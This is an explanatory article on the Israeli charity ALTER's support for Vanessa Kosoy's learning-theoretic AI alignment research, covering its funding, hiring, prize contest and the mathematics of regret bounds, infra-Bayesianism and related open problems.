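# ALTER's support for the learning-theoretic AI alignment agenda

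## ALTER, Vanessa Kosoy and the research programme it chose to support

The Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER) is a small Israeli charity that does research and advocacy on catastrophic risks. Since 2022 it has supported the learning-theoretic agenda, a research programme in which Vanessa Kosoy is trying to build a general mathematical theory of agents that learn. Kosoy intends the theory to help solve AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue their users' actual goals. With a good enough theory, researchers could define precisely what it means for an AI to be aligned and then prove, under explicit assumptions, that a particular design meets the definition. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy (2023) wrote that progress per hour of work had been good but that most of the work still lay ahead.

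### A charity with several causes

David Manheim, ALTER's director, began setting up the organisation in 2021 to build up academic and policy work in Israel on preventing catastrophic and existential risks. ALTER announced its launch in June 2022. By then it had incorporated as an *amutah*, an Israeli non-profit association, and hired Naham Shapiro as operations manager. The EA Infrastructure Fund had provided the start-up money, and the Long-Term Future Fund had paid Manheim's salary for six months. Both funds make grants with donations from the effective altruism movement. In the launch announcement, ALTER also mentioned that a researcher had accepted an offer to do mathematics related to Kosoy's agenda.

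The agenda has never been the charity's main business. ALTER (2023) listed six projects it had run since its founding, and support for Kosoy was one of them. ALTER had also organised an AI safety conference at the Technion, with Stuart Russell among the speakers, and a closed question session with Eliezer Yudkowsky. It had worked with the foreign ministry to bring Israel closer to the Biological Weapons Convention, and had surveyed Israeli use of metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and so can reveal unknown pathogens. The sixth project was a campaign to put iodine in table salt. ALTER estimates that iodine deficiency lowers the IQ of the median child born in Israel by 4 points.

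ALTER's policy work has grown since then. ALTER (2024) reported that it had joined the AI safety consortium of NIST, the US standards institute, and that Manheim would consult for the RAND Corporation on biological risk. A year later, ALTER had grants only for AI policy (ALTER, 2025), and Kosoy's research team had become a separate organisation, though her salary still passes through ALTER. At the end of 2025, ALTER (2025) announced that the salt campaign had won a commitment from the health ministry to regulate. The rule was in regulatory review by mid-2026. ALTER (2026) describes AI policy and standards as its primary focus, with Manheim taking part in international committees on topics such as human oversight of AI systems.

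The mathematics looks less marginal when measured by funding. The EA Forum's *Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience*, an encyclopaedia entry that Manheim last edited in May 2024, lists a little over $1.2 million in grants to ALTER. Of this, $316,900 was for learning-theoretic work, and most of another $320,000 went back to the funder. By those figures, the agenda accounted for roughly a third of the money ALTER had received and kept.

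### Kosoy and Appel before ALTER

Kosoy came to alignment research from the software industry. In a December 2023 interview with Will Petillo, she said that after a bachelor's degree in mathematics she had worked mostly as an algorithm engineer in computer vision and had run a start-up. About ten years before the interview, she came across papers by Jürgen Schmidhuber and Marcus Hutter on mathematical models of general intelligence. She began to write up her own ideas on LessWrong, a forum whose members have long discussed AI risk. She was then invited to workshops, and eventually the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to work on existential risk from AI, offered to pay her. A later grant from the Long-Term Future Fund let her work on the agenda full time.

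MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund continued to fund Kosoy after ALTER began supporting her work, so ALTER's support added to what she already had. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated application for money to hire a third researcher, Kosoy lists both funders among the sources of the previous year's budget and notes that their grants went to her directly.

Kosoy's main collaborator is Alexander Appel, who publishes online as Diffractor. They were writing together well before ALTER existed, and the *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* includes their 2016 work on optimal polynomial-time estimators. ALTER announced in 2024 that its American sister project had hired Appel "in the midst of MIRI shifting focus away from mathematical AI safety". This suggests that MIRI had previously funded Appel, though ALTER did not say so directly.

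MIRI turned to outreach and policy because its leaders thought too little time remained for theory. Kosoy, by contrast, told Petillo that she expected multiple decades before AI posed an existential risk, and that if regulation succeeded in delaying dangerous AI, someone would still have to use the time to solve the problem. Her estimate dates from the end of 2023, and a much shorter one would weaken the case for a programme that starts from foundations. Kosoy was optimistic that the agenda would lead to a solution but much less sure that it would do so in time.

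### Why a theory, and why a theory of agents

The argument begins with the limits of experiment. An engineer can measure how today's AI systems behave and extend the trend, but cannot tell from the measurements where the trend will break or whether it will survive a change of algorithm. In the interview with Petillo, Kosoy compared this to climate science without physics, where researchers would have a correlation between carbon dioxide and temperature but could not settle whether one causes the other. Trial and error can repair ordinary faults but not a failure that kills everyone.

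Kosoy's model for what theory could supply is cryptography. A cryptographer proves that a protocol is secure if certain assumptions hold, so any argument about its security becomes an argument about those assumptions. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* acknowledges that this leaves work to do, since a provably secure protocol does not help a person who uses a birthday as a password. Kosoy also expects theory to help even without a proof. People who know what heat, work and entropy are reason better about engines when they calculate nothing, and she thinks the same would hold for people who design AI.

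Kosoy thinks the theory has to be about agents because both the danger and the remedy involve them. By an agent she means a system that builds sophisticated models of the world and uses them to make long-term plans towards its goals. Such an AI with the wrong goals could cause a catastrophe. Building an AI that is merely harmless would not prevent this, because somebody else could still build a dangerous one, so Kosoy wants aligned systems strong enough to defend against it. This leads her to a dilemma about any feature of intelligent agency that researchers do not understand. If a new AI lacks the feature, it is probably too weak to protect anyone. If it has the feature, nobody knows why or how, and it is probably misaligned, since alignment is a small target. She concludes that any fundamental question about agency bears on alignment, even if it looks unrelated.

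The agenda's demand for completeness depends heavily on the first half of the dilemma. Someone who thinks that weaker AI tools together with human institutions could give enough protection need not accept that half, and then has much less reason to accept the demand.

### What a regret bound guarantees

Kosoy starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfect agent. AIXI considers every computer program as a possible account of its surroundings, gives more initial weight to shorter programs, updates the weights based on what it observes, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, because some of the programs never halt and no general method can identify which. Even with unlimited computing power, AIXI could do badly in the world it is actually in, because it only maximises its average performance over all the worlds it considers.

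Learning theory closes this gap with a different kind of promise. The *hypothesis class* is the set of possible environments that an agent considers, where an environment is a rule that fixes the chances of each observation and reward given what has happened so far. The agent's *regret* over T rounds is the reward it loses compared with a stated benchmark, usually the best policy for the true environment:

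regret(T) = expected total reward of the best policy − expected total reward of the agent

A regret bound is a theorem that caps this quantity for every environment in the class. The cap is useful when it grows more slowly than T. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the bound is 10√T. After 100 rounds the bound allows a loss of 100, which is the largest loss possible, so it guarantees nothing. After 10,000 rounds it allows 1,000, or 0.1 per round, and after a million rounds 0.01 per round. Whichever environment the agent is in, it ends up doing almost as well as if it had known the environment from the start, and the bound shows how long this takes. For alignment the rate matters as much as the limit, because an AI that needed a billion years of observation to learn human values would be useless.

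Kosoy considers this criterion very important. In an exchange about *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, she said that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have vanishing regret on average over some natural prior (an initial assignment of probabilities to environments). She added that the deep learning versions also satisfy such bounds.

Two examples in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* show how easily a bound can fail. In one environment, action A leads to a state that gives a reward of 0 per round forever, and action B leads to a state that gives 1. A second environment swaps the two. The agent chooses once and cannot go back. Either choice loses it 1 per round forever in one of the environments, and choosing by coin toss loses it an average of 0.5 per round in both. Kosoy calls such irreversible changes *traps*. Standard theory mostly assumes them away, though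 they are common in the real world.

The other example has no traps. An agent uses a terminal that gives reward only after the agent types the right password, and a wrong digit string sends it back to the start. A 20-bit password takes only 20 bits to describe, but there are about a million possibilities and the agent can only try them one by one. This rules out a bound under which simple environments are always quick to learn, at least if simplicity is measured in the obvious way, by description length.

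### Why the true world is missing from the agent's list

Both examples assume *realizability*, which means that the true environment is in the agent's hypothesis class. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* argues that this will not hold in practice. To learn efficiently, an agent must be able to work out a nearly optimal policy for each hypothesis it considers, and this usually requires enough computation to simulate each one. The real world contains the agent itself, other agents and a great deal else, and simulating all of it would take far more computation than the agent has, so the true environment is not in its hypothesis class.

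If two agents, Alice and Bob, each predict the other by simulation, then Alice must simulate Bob simulating Alice, and so on without end. Game theorists call this the "grain of truth" problem.

In a discussion of the theory, Vinayak Pathak accepts that a learner cannot simulate a process more complex than itself but doubts that learning always needs an exact simulation. The doubt is reasonable, since people predict traffic without simulating drivers. It leaves open what can be proved about an agent whose every hypothesis is at best approximately right. Learning theorists have a well-developed approach for the simpler tasks of classification and prediction: they compare the learner with the best available hypothesis instead of the truth. There are fewer results for agents whose actions change what happens next. Those results tend to include a loss in every round that grows with the distance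 between the truth and the nearest hypothesis and does not go away with experience.

### Credal sets and the maximin rule

Kosoy's own answer, which she developed with Appel, is *infra-Bayesianism*. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis assigns a probability to everything that might be observed. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe some features of the world and leave the rest unspecified. The theory's basic object is a *credal set*, a convex set of probability distributions used when no single distribution is justified. "Convex" means that any weighted average of distributions in the set is also in the set. Appel and Kosoy also work with a more general object, the infradistribution, and a rule for updating it on new evidence so that later choices stay consistent with earlier plans.

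In infra-Bayesianism, an agent with a credal set follows the *maximin rule*, choosing the action whose worst expected reward over the set is highest. Kosoy pictures this as a game against an adversary called Murphy, who picks the least favourable distribution consistent with the agent's knowledge.

Suppose a bet pays 1 if it wins and nothing if it loses. An agent knows only that the probability of winning is between 0.3 and 0.6, and it can take a sure 0.4 instead. Under the maximin rule, the agent values the bet at its worst case, 0.3, and takes the sure payment. A Bayesian has to act on a single probability, and one who puts it at 0.45 takes the bet because its expected value is more than 0.4. If the true probability is 0.6, the maximin agent gives up 0.2 in expectation, and if it is 0.3, the Bayesian gives up 0.1. The maximin agent would also take the bet if new evidence raised the bottom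 of the range above 0.4.

The benchmark for regret changes along with the rule. Kosoy and Appel compare an infra-Bayesian agent with the best reward a policy could secure against Murphy, which is 0.4 per round in this example. An agent that always takes the sure payment has no regret in this sense, even if the true probability is 0.6 and a better-informed gambler would earn more. The guarantee therefore covers worlds the agent cannot fully describe, but it ensures only a minimum reward. Published theorems now establish bounds of this type in several settings. Kosoy thinks her own result, for a version of the multi-armed bandit problem, gives firmer grounds for believing that infra-Bayesianism is a viable approach.

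Kosoy prefers worst-case reasoning to other ways of handling an incomplete hypothesis class partly because of Newcomb's problem. In this thought experiment, a predictor called Omega fills an opaque box with $1,000,000 only if it predicts that the agent will leave behind a second box containing $1,000. Omega simulates the agent, so the agent cannot simulate Omega. Kosoy told Petillo that she treats the problem as a special case of the situation where the agent's hypothesis class lacks the true hypothesis. She has shown that infra-Bayesian agents behave optimally in problems of this sort, and in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she wrote that she saw no way to get the same result from the other approaches. This argument will be less persuasive to readers who consider Newcomb's problem a curiosity.

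### Physicalism and a sketch of an aligned AI

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* extends the theory to address another fault in AIXI. AIXI measures the simplicity of a hypothesis by the length of the shortest program that describes the agent's own actions and observations, rather than the world that produces them. In the physicalist version, hypotheses describe the physical world and the computations that run in it, and the agent is one such computation with no privileged place. The original framework implied a "monotonicity principle", under which an agent could not treat the mere running of a computation as bad. This is hard to reconcile with human values, since people object to some things happening at all.

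Kosoy has also outlined how the theory might lead to an aligned AI, in a proposal called physicalist superimitation. The AI would work out which computations the universe is running, pick out those that are agents, and identify its user among them by the tight loop of cause and effect between the AI and the user. It would then infer the user's goals from the user's past and pursue them more capably than the user could. Kosoy defines success as optimising the user's goals, as judged by the user's own beliefs. The proposal is informal, and in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she justifies the programme by the general need for a theory of agents, a need that would remain if this design failed.

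### What Kosoy has revised

Kosoy first set out the agenda in 2018. Five years later she still mostly agreed with its philosophy, but its research directions had changed, as had its priorities to a lesser degree. She wrote the 2023 account partly because readers were treating infra-Bayesianism as the whole programme. The programme also includes the search for a prior that is rich enough to describe the real world but still computationally tractable, and the study of agents that learn about computations by running them.

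Kosoy has since added notes correcting parts of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, published in 2023. In them she concedes that a conjecture about inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour is false as stated, though other versions may be true, and that a class of environments she had introduced as new was already in the literature under another name. In a later review of the post, she reported a proposed solution to the monotonicity problem, which she called by far the biggest issue with physicalism. She also offered a conjecture that would derive the maximin rule from more basic axioms. If true, the conjecture would answer much of the worry that the rule is arbitrary, but for now the rule is justified mainly by the theorems that follow from it. Her preferred approach to multiple agents, "infra-Bayesian haggling", did not exist in 2023.

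The programme's emphasis has also shifted. Kosoy's funding application puts compositional learning theory first. This is the study of how a learner can exploit the fact that the world is made of parts. It might also explain why deep learning generalises as well as it does, a question she largely left to mainstream academics in 2023.

Nate Soares, of MIRI, argued that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that adding people to a programme gains little. Kosoy replied that her agenda had many well-defined problems that people could work on in parallel, and in the later review she still considered the number of competent researchers to be the bottleneck. If she is right, a charity with modest funds could speed up the work by finding mathematicians, even if it had none of its own.

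## Hiring mathematicians: the first post and the team that followed

ALTER began looking for a mathematician before it formally announced its launch. Kosoy advertised the post in April 2022 in *Hiring a mathematician to work on the learning-theoretic AI alignment agenda*, published on the EA Forum and the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical alignment research. A grant from the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was to fund the salary.

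### The terms of the 2022 post

The job was full-time and remote, open to people in most countries, and the hire had to start that year. Pay ranged from 60,000 to 180,000 dollars a year, depending on the candidate's record. Kosoy required a history of mathematical research that included proofs of original, non-trivial theorems. She expected most candidates to have a doctorate in theoretical computer science, mathematics or theoretical physics, but did not require one. A background in learning theory, algorithmic information theory, computational complexity or functional analysis counted in a candidate's favour.

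Kosoy listed ten open problems and described each in a sentence or two. The researcher could choose any of them or propose a different direction if Kosoy judged it important enough for the agenda's wider goals. Kosoy expected the researcher to produce results "with minimal or no guidance". The researcher would write these up for academic journals and conferences or for informal venues such as the Alignment Forum. Kosoy and ALTER would rate the work by its estimated effect on AI risk rather than by the usual academic measures.

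These terms gave a newcomer a lot of freedom but also left them a lot to learn. A good mathematician can start proving things about a precisely stated problem, but would have to understand what the agenda was for to propose a new direction or guess which theorem would do most to reduce AI risk. Kosoy linked to a longer account of the agenda but warned in a footnote that its list of open problems was out of date.

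Few people had that understanding in 2022. AXRP (2021), a podcast about research on existential risk from AI, had devoted an episode to infra-Bayesianism. Its host, Daniel Filan, interviewed Kosoy again in the month of the advertisement, and *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022) gave a technical overview of the newer extension. Otherwise, newcomers had mainly the original posts to learn from. When a reader of the advertisement asked how to build the skills for such work, the advice was to go through the infra-Bayesianism posts in order, starting with the one on basic inframeasure theory, and then to help develop problem sets for them.

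A reader on the EA Forum asked how much a candidate needed to know about alignment, and suggested advertising on a site for academic mathematics jobs if the answer was "not much". Kosoy replied that such knowledge was helpful but not strictly necessary. She intended to advertise more widely in future, but she did not understand the academic job market and did not want to spend much effort studying it at the time. She said that perhaps she should advertise there if posting on one website was enough. The reader looked into two such sites and reported that each charged employers several hundred dollars, and that it was unclear whether they took remote jobs. The job was open to mathematicians who had never thought about alignment, but Kosoy at first advertised it mainly where people already interested in alignment would see it.

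She set no deadline. Applications would stay open for two weeks to six months, depending on their number and quality. Two readers with master's-level training asked whether they should apply without a research record. They learned that the post was for people who could already contribute at a very high level, though ALTER was willing to discuss financial support or further training for others. One of them had also seen a job at MIRI and wondered if it was the same one, but it was a separate job with different duties and requirements.

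### Whether leading academics would come

When a reader asked how she had set the salary range, Kosoy said she had used the pay of US academics across all ranks. Another reader asked whom she would pick if she could have anyone. She tentatively ("I dunno, maybe") named Maria-Florina Balcan and Constantinos Daskalakis, two of the best-known theoretical computer scientists working on learning and games.

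One commenter took the answer seriously and asked whether anyone had contacted them. The commenter thought the salary was high enough that any academic would at least take the call, and that those who were not interested themselves might accept an endowment for their laboratory to work on the problems, or recommend current and former students.

A second commenter thought this far too optimistic. Balcan and Daskalakis, the commenter wrote, surely earned more than 150,000 dollars a year, and more likely 200,000. They also had tenure and some of the best graduate students in the world. By that estimate, moving to ALTER at the top of its salary range would have meant a pay cut of 20,000 dollars a year for either of them, as well as giving up tenure. The commenter conceded that they might pass some of the open problems on to their students.

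The objection is convincing for senior professors, but less so for researchers who have just finished a doctorate and have no tenure to lose. The lower part of the range was presumably meant for them. A third commenter pointed out that academics who would not leave their jobs might still work on a problem part-time, and that the right person part-time could achieve more than the wrong person full-time. The advertised post did not allow part-time work, but ALTER encouraged people who could not yet work full-time to apply and explain their circumstances, in case it could support them in some other way.

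Someone also asked how long the job would last. The answer was until alignment was solved or the AI apocalypse came or, more practically, until one side was dissatisfied or the money ran out.

### Vadim Weinstein and ALTER's verdict

On 12 June 2022, less than eight weeks after the post was advertised, ALTER reported in its launch announcement that a researcher had accepted an offer. In January 2023 it named the mathematician it had hired as Vadim Weinstein. He was working on AI safety with Kosoy, and ALTER said it was "excited about potential progress".

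By then the funding was in doubt. FTX had gone bankrupt in November 2022, and ALTER had set the remaining grant aside in a separate account until its legal status was clear. ALTER was looking for another way to pay for Weinstein's work. It wrote that other funders were very interested, but that it had not yet settled the arrangements.

In June 2023 ALTER listed the appointment under "Challenges and Missteps", writing that its first hire for Kosoy's agenda had been "not as successful as hoped". It did not name the hire, but Weinstein was the only mathematician it had reported hiring. By then ALTER had been promised replacement money from a donor lottery (donors pool their money and one of them, drawn at random, decides where it goes) and was recruiting a new researcher. Weinstein's appointment therefore seems to have lasted about a year at most.

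This is very little to judge an appointment by. ALTER did not explain what it had hoped for, and it mentioned no theorem, paper or post from the work in either update. The phrase could describe a year without results or one with some useful results but fewer than expected. It is only the employer's assessment, and there is nothing from Weinstein about how the year went. He also spent part of the time without secure funding, though ALTER did not connect this with the outcome.

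According to ALTER, Kosoy planned to give future researchers more interaction and guidance, which reversed one of the main terms of the 2022 advertisement. She also planned to hire people only once she and ALTER understood their concrete plans for work in the area. Under the 2022 terms, a researcher could choose a problem after taking the job.

Both changes would take up Kosoy's time. Many people may be able to work on the agenda in parallel, as she told Soares, but if each new person needs regular guidance from her, the programme can add people only as fast as she can supervise them.

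A research manager might have relieved her of some of this. ALTER called the position critical, but had no funding for it and thought a suitable candidate might be hard to find. It wanted the manager to be part of a larger programme, with several researchers and an internship scheme or academic workshops, but described all these plans as very tentative.

### Szucs, Appel and Kosoy

The next researcher was Gergely Szucs, who worked for a new project in the United States. The project operated under a fiscal sponsor, Ashgro, a registered charity that receives and administers money for projects with no legal body of their own. When ALTER reported the appointment at the end of 2023, it described the project as independent, though the Israeli charity was supporting its work. The project appears on its donation page as the *ALTER (Affiliate Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources) Project*,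 and the charity calls it ALTER-US.

ALTER could specify what Szucs would work on, as its new approach to hiring required. He was completing a project in infra-Bayesian physicalism. He tentatively planned to work next on regret bounds for infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning, possibly using decision-estimation coefficients, which measure how hard it is to learn while acting.

Szucs also had Kosoy's help. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Szucs, 2024), a post that came out of the first project, credits her with the question that inspired it, several of the core ideas, feedback and mentorship. That is much more than the "minimal or no guidance" in the advertisement. It does not prove that she helped Szucs more than she had helped Weinstein, because the advertisement shows only what ALTER offered in advance, and ALTER says Weinstein also worked with her.

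In mid-2024 ALTER reported that Appel had joined the American project, as MIRI moved away from mathematical work. Appel already knew the agenda. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Appel (writing as Diffractor) and Kosoy, had publicly presented the theory as the product of five months of joint work, which grew out of Appel's interest in Kosoy's scattered posts about incomplete models.

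Kosoy herself became an employee of ALTER in 2024. She had been on its board since the beginning, but when the charity advertised its first post she was, as Filan introduced her, a research associate at MIRI. At the end of 2024 ALTER reported that she had joined as a researcher to work on the Safeguarded AI programme of ARIA, the British government's agency for ambitious research. She was principal investigator for the project and managed the team in the United States. Supervising researchers was now part of her job, whereas in 2022 she had offered to work alongside a new researcher while holding a position elsewhere.

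The agenda now had three paid researchers. In July 2025 ALTER announced that Szucs had decided to leave to pursue interests unrelated to mathematics or AI alignment. He had stayed for one and a half to two years. By then the team had separated from ALTER and become the group now called CORAL.

The team has also worked with people who are not on its staff. In mid-2025 Kosoy was collaborating with Jean-Marie Droz on ambidistributions, which describe an agent that has some control over its environment but is unsure how the environment behaves. She was also mentoring Matthias Mayer through PIBBSS, a fellowship programme for AI safety research. At the end of that year ALTER wrote only that her research "with several others" was continuing.

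| Researcher | Position | Dates | Known connection with the agenda beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vadim Weinstein | Mathematician at ALTER | Hired in 2022; ALTER was recruiting a new researcher by June 2023 | ALTER mentioned none |
| Gergely Szucs | Researcher at ALTER-US, later CORAL | Second half of 2023 to mid-2025 | At work on a physicalism project by the end of 2023 |
| Alexander Appel | Researcher at ALTER-US, later CORAL | From the first half of 2024 | Developed infra-Bayesianism with Kosoy |
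| Vanessa Kosoy | Researcher at ALTER; research lead at CORAL | ALTER employee from 2024 | Founded the agenda |

### A team of two

The four people ALTER appointed differed widely in how much they had to learn. Weinstein was hired through an open advertisement that did not require knowledge of alignment. Szucs was partway through a physicalism project when ALTER first reported on his work, though ALTER did not say whether he had begun it before his appointment. Appel and Kosoy had created much of the mathematics themselves.

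The record is consistent with the view that the agenda should hire only people who already know it, but cannot establish this, because other things besides prior knowledge changed after 2022. Szucs had a definite project and documented mentoring from Kosoy, and he worked for a different organisation with different funding. The comparison also relies heavily on Appel and Kosoy, who already knew the theory because it was their own. Their appointments show that the new arrangements could pay experienced researchers, but give little evidence about how a capable outsider could become one.

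Kosoy's application for money to hire a third researcher, apparently written after Szucs left, lists CORAL's team as herself and Appel, who had worked together before ALTER existed. In between, ALTER and its American sister project had hired two other mathematicians, but neither was still on the team. Hiring had helped keep the original pair at work, but it had not solved the harder problem of making the team permanently larger.

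No senior academic joined the staff, although some readers had hoped in 2022 that one would. Kosoy instead made the connection with academia by becoming a student herself. On her LessWrong profile in September 2026, she described herself as CORAL's research lead, ALTER's director of AI research and a doctoral student in Shay Moran's group at the Technion in Haifa, Israel. She wrote that her doctoral research and her work for CORAL and ALTER are "one and the same". As a member of the group, she works among other learning theorists, the kind of people the 2022 advertisement was meant to attract.

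In the application for a third researcher, Kosoy described a different kind of post from the one she had advertised in 2022. She planned to find and hire a suitable person, train them, and work with them on new papers in CORAL's main research areas. The money would have covered about a year of salary, employment costs, overheads and conference travel. A year is not long to learn the theory and then produce publishable results with it.

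Kosoy also listed the ways the project could fail. CORAL might not find anyone suitable, the person it hired might not be skilled enough, or the chosen line of research might lead nowhere. The application, posted on the funding site Manifund, raised nothing.

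## The 50,000 dollar prize and the open problems it named

In September 2022, three months after its first mathematician accepted an offer, ALTER tried another way of finding people for the agenda. It offered 50,000 dollars for the best substantial contribution submitted before 1 October 2023. Kosoy wrote the announcement and posted it on the AI Alignment Forum, LessWrong and the EA Forum. Entrants had to work on one of eight topics, most of which the announcement described in a single sentence. Seven months into the contest, she explained the mathematics behind the topics more fully in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, partly to help potential entrants.

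### Measuring intelligence and inferring goals

The list began with a definition of intelligence that Kosoy had built from algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had already defined a similar measure. They score a policy (a complete rule for choosing actions) by its average reward across all computable environments, giving simpler environments more weight. Kosoy objects that the score depends heavily on the programming language used to measure simplicity. Legg and Hutter also fix in advance what counts as reward, so their measure doesn't help find out what an unfamiliar system is trying to do.

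On Kosoy's measure, a policy has a high degree of agency if a simple goal explains it well:

agency = length of the shortest program that achieves the goal at least as well − length of the shortest description of the goal

The calculation uses whichever goal makes the difference largest. (The full definition also counts the prior beliefs that go with the goal.) Suppose the shortest program for a certain chess-playing policy is 1,000 bits long, winning at chess takes 100 bits to describe, and no program under 900 bits plays as well. The policy then scores 800. The goal of behaving exactly as this policy does would give a score of roughly zero, because that goal takes about 1,000 bits to describe. A rock scores close to zero with any goal, because a very short program also does nothing. AIXI's score is infinite. Beyond a few simple properties, Kosoy knew little about the measure in 2023. For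 example, she expected nearly all randomly generated policies to score low but had not proved it.

The second topic was value learning, in which an AI infers what a person wants from their behaviour. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann had argued that behaviour alone can hardly settle this, because any behaviour fits the goal of behaving that way. Kosoy replies that such contrived goals score badly on her measure. While the contest was open, she published a conjecture that two goals with the same perfectly optimal policy must be essentially the same. She later conceded that the conjecture was false as stated.

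Even a true version would leave a gap. Kosoy expects the inference of an agent's goal to become exact only as the agent approaches perfection, and an AI cannot help a perfect agent do any better. With an ordinary human, the AI's mistakes about the goal could cancel out whatever it gains by pursuing that goal more skilfully.

### Physicalism and infra-Bayesian logic

For infra-Bayesian physicalism, ALTER invited entrants to take up any of the research directions in Kosoy's original article. The theory is motivated by a problem with AIXI, whose hypotheses describe its observations rather than the world itself. Physicists can describe the world with short equations about particles or fields, but equations for the colour at each point on a physicist's retina would be enormously complicated.

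An agent that measures everything from its own viewpoint may give a lot of weight to the hypothesis that somebody is simulating that viewpoint. Two such agents could see nearly the same evidence and settle on different simulation hypotheses, each centered on the agent that believes it. Kosoy conjectures that two physicalist agents with similar priors and mostly shared evidence would come to agree. Agreement matters for alignment because she wants an AI to act on its user's beliefs as well as the user's goals.

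Infra-Bayesian logic was a separate topic. In ordinary logic, the meaning of a statement such as "the box is full" is the set of situations in which it is true. Infra-Bayesian logic instead uses an infradistribution, the generalised credal set from Kosoy and Appel's theory, as the meaning of a statement. A statement can therefore express partial knowledge, such as that the box is full with probability at least 0.7.

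Kosoy wants a language of this kind because realistic environments have too many states to list. A hundred objects with two possible states each have 2¹⁰⁰ joint states, or about 10³⁰, but a few sentences might describe how the objects behave. The logic was unfinished when she wrote about it in 2023. The version that seemed most natural for describing environments still had technical gaps in its definition of meaning, and a more limited version without those gaps looked less useful. There were also hints that the simplest version might be easier to compute with than ordinary logic.

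### Games between learning agents

Two topics concerned several agents. In a population game, large numbers of players meet in random groups and almost never face the same opponent twice. Kosoy already knew that a population of learning agents has resting points under very mild conditions. If the players care enough about the future, each resting point is close to a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. She did not know whether a population that started elsewhere would ever settle at a resting point.

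ALTER asked in particular whether infra-Bayesianism helps with the grain-of-truth problem, the endless regress of agents that simulate each other. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein had proposed a solution with "reflective oracles", imaginary devices that answer questions about agents that themselves consult the device. Many such oracles are possible, and the solution works only if every agent uses the same one, so in effect somebody has to coordinate the design of all the agents beforehand.

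An infra-Bayesian agent does not need an exact model of its opponent. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, each player can treat the other as Murphy, the adversary in the maximin rule. Two such players who can randomise will converge to a Nash equilibrium, provided each has the right game in its hypothesis class. Most interactions between agents are not zero-sum, and Murphy is a poor model of an opponent who would also gain from cooperation. The open question was how much of the convergence result holds in these other games.

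The other topic was a set of conjectures about superrationality. Superrational players cooperate because they expect others who reason the same way to reach the same decision. Standard game theory does not predict this cooperation, but Kosoy suspected that it might follow from thermodynamic Nash equilibria, in which players choose better options more often but don't always choose the best one. A number called the temperature sets how random their choices are.

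She illustrates the idea with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, suppose that two players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and a lone cooperator nothing. They can either always defect or play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move. Over 1,000 rounds a player earns:

| Player's strategy | Against constant defection | Against tit-for-tat |
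|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1,000 | 1,004 |
| Tit-for-tat | 999 | 3,000 |

Constant defection by both players is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches to tit-for-tat loses a point. But at a temperature of 10 points, losing one point hardly matters, so either player will choose tit-for-tat about 47% of the time when facing constant defection. Against an opponent who mixes the strategies this way, tit-for-tat earns about 1,950 points on average and constant defection about 1,000, so both players move almost entirely to tit-for-tat and stay there.

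Kosoy conjectures that this happens in every repeated game in which the players' strategies are simple machines with enough internal states. As the players look further ahead and the temperature falls at a suitable rate, their play should approach an outcome in which no player can do better without another doing worse. If the conjecture is true, cooperation in these games would not require a new theory of rationality.

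### Agents that run programs

The "infra-Bayesian Turing reinforcement learning setting" models an agent that can act on the world and can also run any program and look at the output. Kosoy's agent has beliefs about what a program will output before running it, and it learns facts about computation by experiment. Similarly, a chess player who knows all the rules still does not know whether a given position is winning, but can find out more by calculating.

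No hypothesis the agent can compute gets all these facts right, for the same reason that no computer can run AIXI. The setting therefore requires a theory that works without a true hypothesis, such as infra-Bayesianism. Scott Garrabrant's logical induction, an earlier method from MIRI, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as proofs arrive. Kosoy objects that its guarantees hold only in the very long run and concern the accuracy of beliefs, whereas she wants guarantees about how well an agent achieves its goals.

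During the contest she renamed these systems "metacognitive agents", because the term "reinforcement learning" normally implies an environment without traps. Running a program rarely does lasting harm, so such an agent could learn about computation by trial and error even where it cannot safely experiment with anything else. Some programs are exceptions, such as one that exploits a flaw in the agent's own hardware.

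### The trap problem

The last topic on the list was a theory of learning in environments with traps. Take the earlier example of two irreversible actions and call them buttons A and B. One pays 1 per round for ever, the other ends all reward for good, and the agent does not know which is which. If it presses A with probability p, its regret over T rounds is:

- pT if A is the bad button
- (1 − p)T if B is the bad button

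The two losses add up to T whatever the agent does, so at least one of them is T/2 or more. Over 10,000 rounds the agent loses at least 5,000 under one hypothesis or the other, and over a million rounds at least 500,000. More experience cannot help, because the agent can only identify the bad button through an experiment that may end all reward.

A Bayesian agent still has a best choice given its beliefs. If it is 90% sure that A is bad, it presses B and expects 0.9 per round. But if B was the bad button, the agent earns nothing from then on, even after it discovers its mistake. A maximin agent can toss a coin and secure an expected 0.5 per round, which is the most that any agent can guarantee here. So rational choice is still possible when there are traps, but they rule out the usual definition of successful learning.

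ALTER suggested starting from a policy that the agent already knows to be safe. Suppose there is a harmless third button, C, which gives a reward of 0.2 per round, and pressing it turns on a light that shows which of the other two buttons is bad. The agent presses C once and the good button from then on, so its total regret is 0.8 however long it plays. Without the light, an agent that won't risk pressing the bad button has to keep pressing C, which adds 0.8 to its regret every round.

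In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy proposes comparing such an agent with the best policy it could have discovered by taking only safe steps. The agent without the light then has no regret, because pressing C is all it could safely learn to do. The proposal works less well for an agent that takes many hypotheses seriously, because it can rarely be certain that a new action is safe and can at best discover this approximately.

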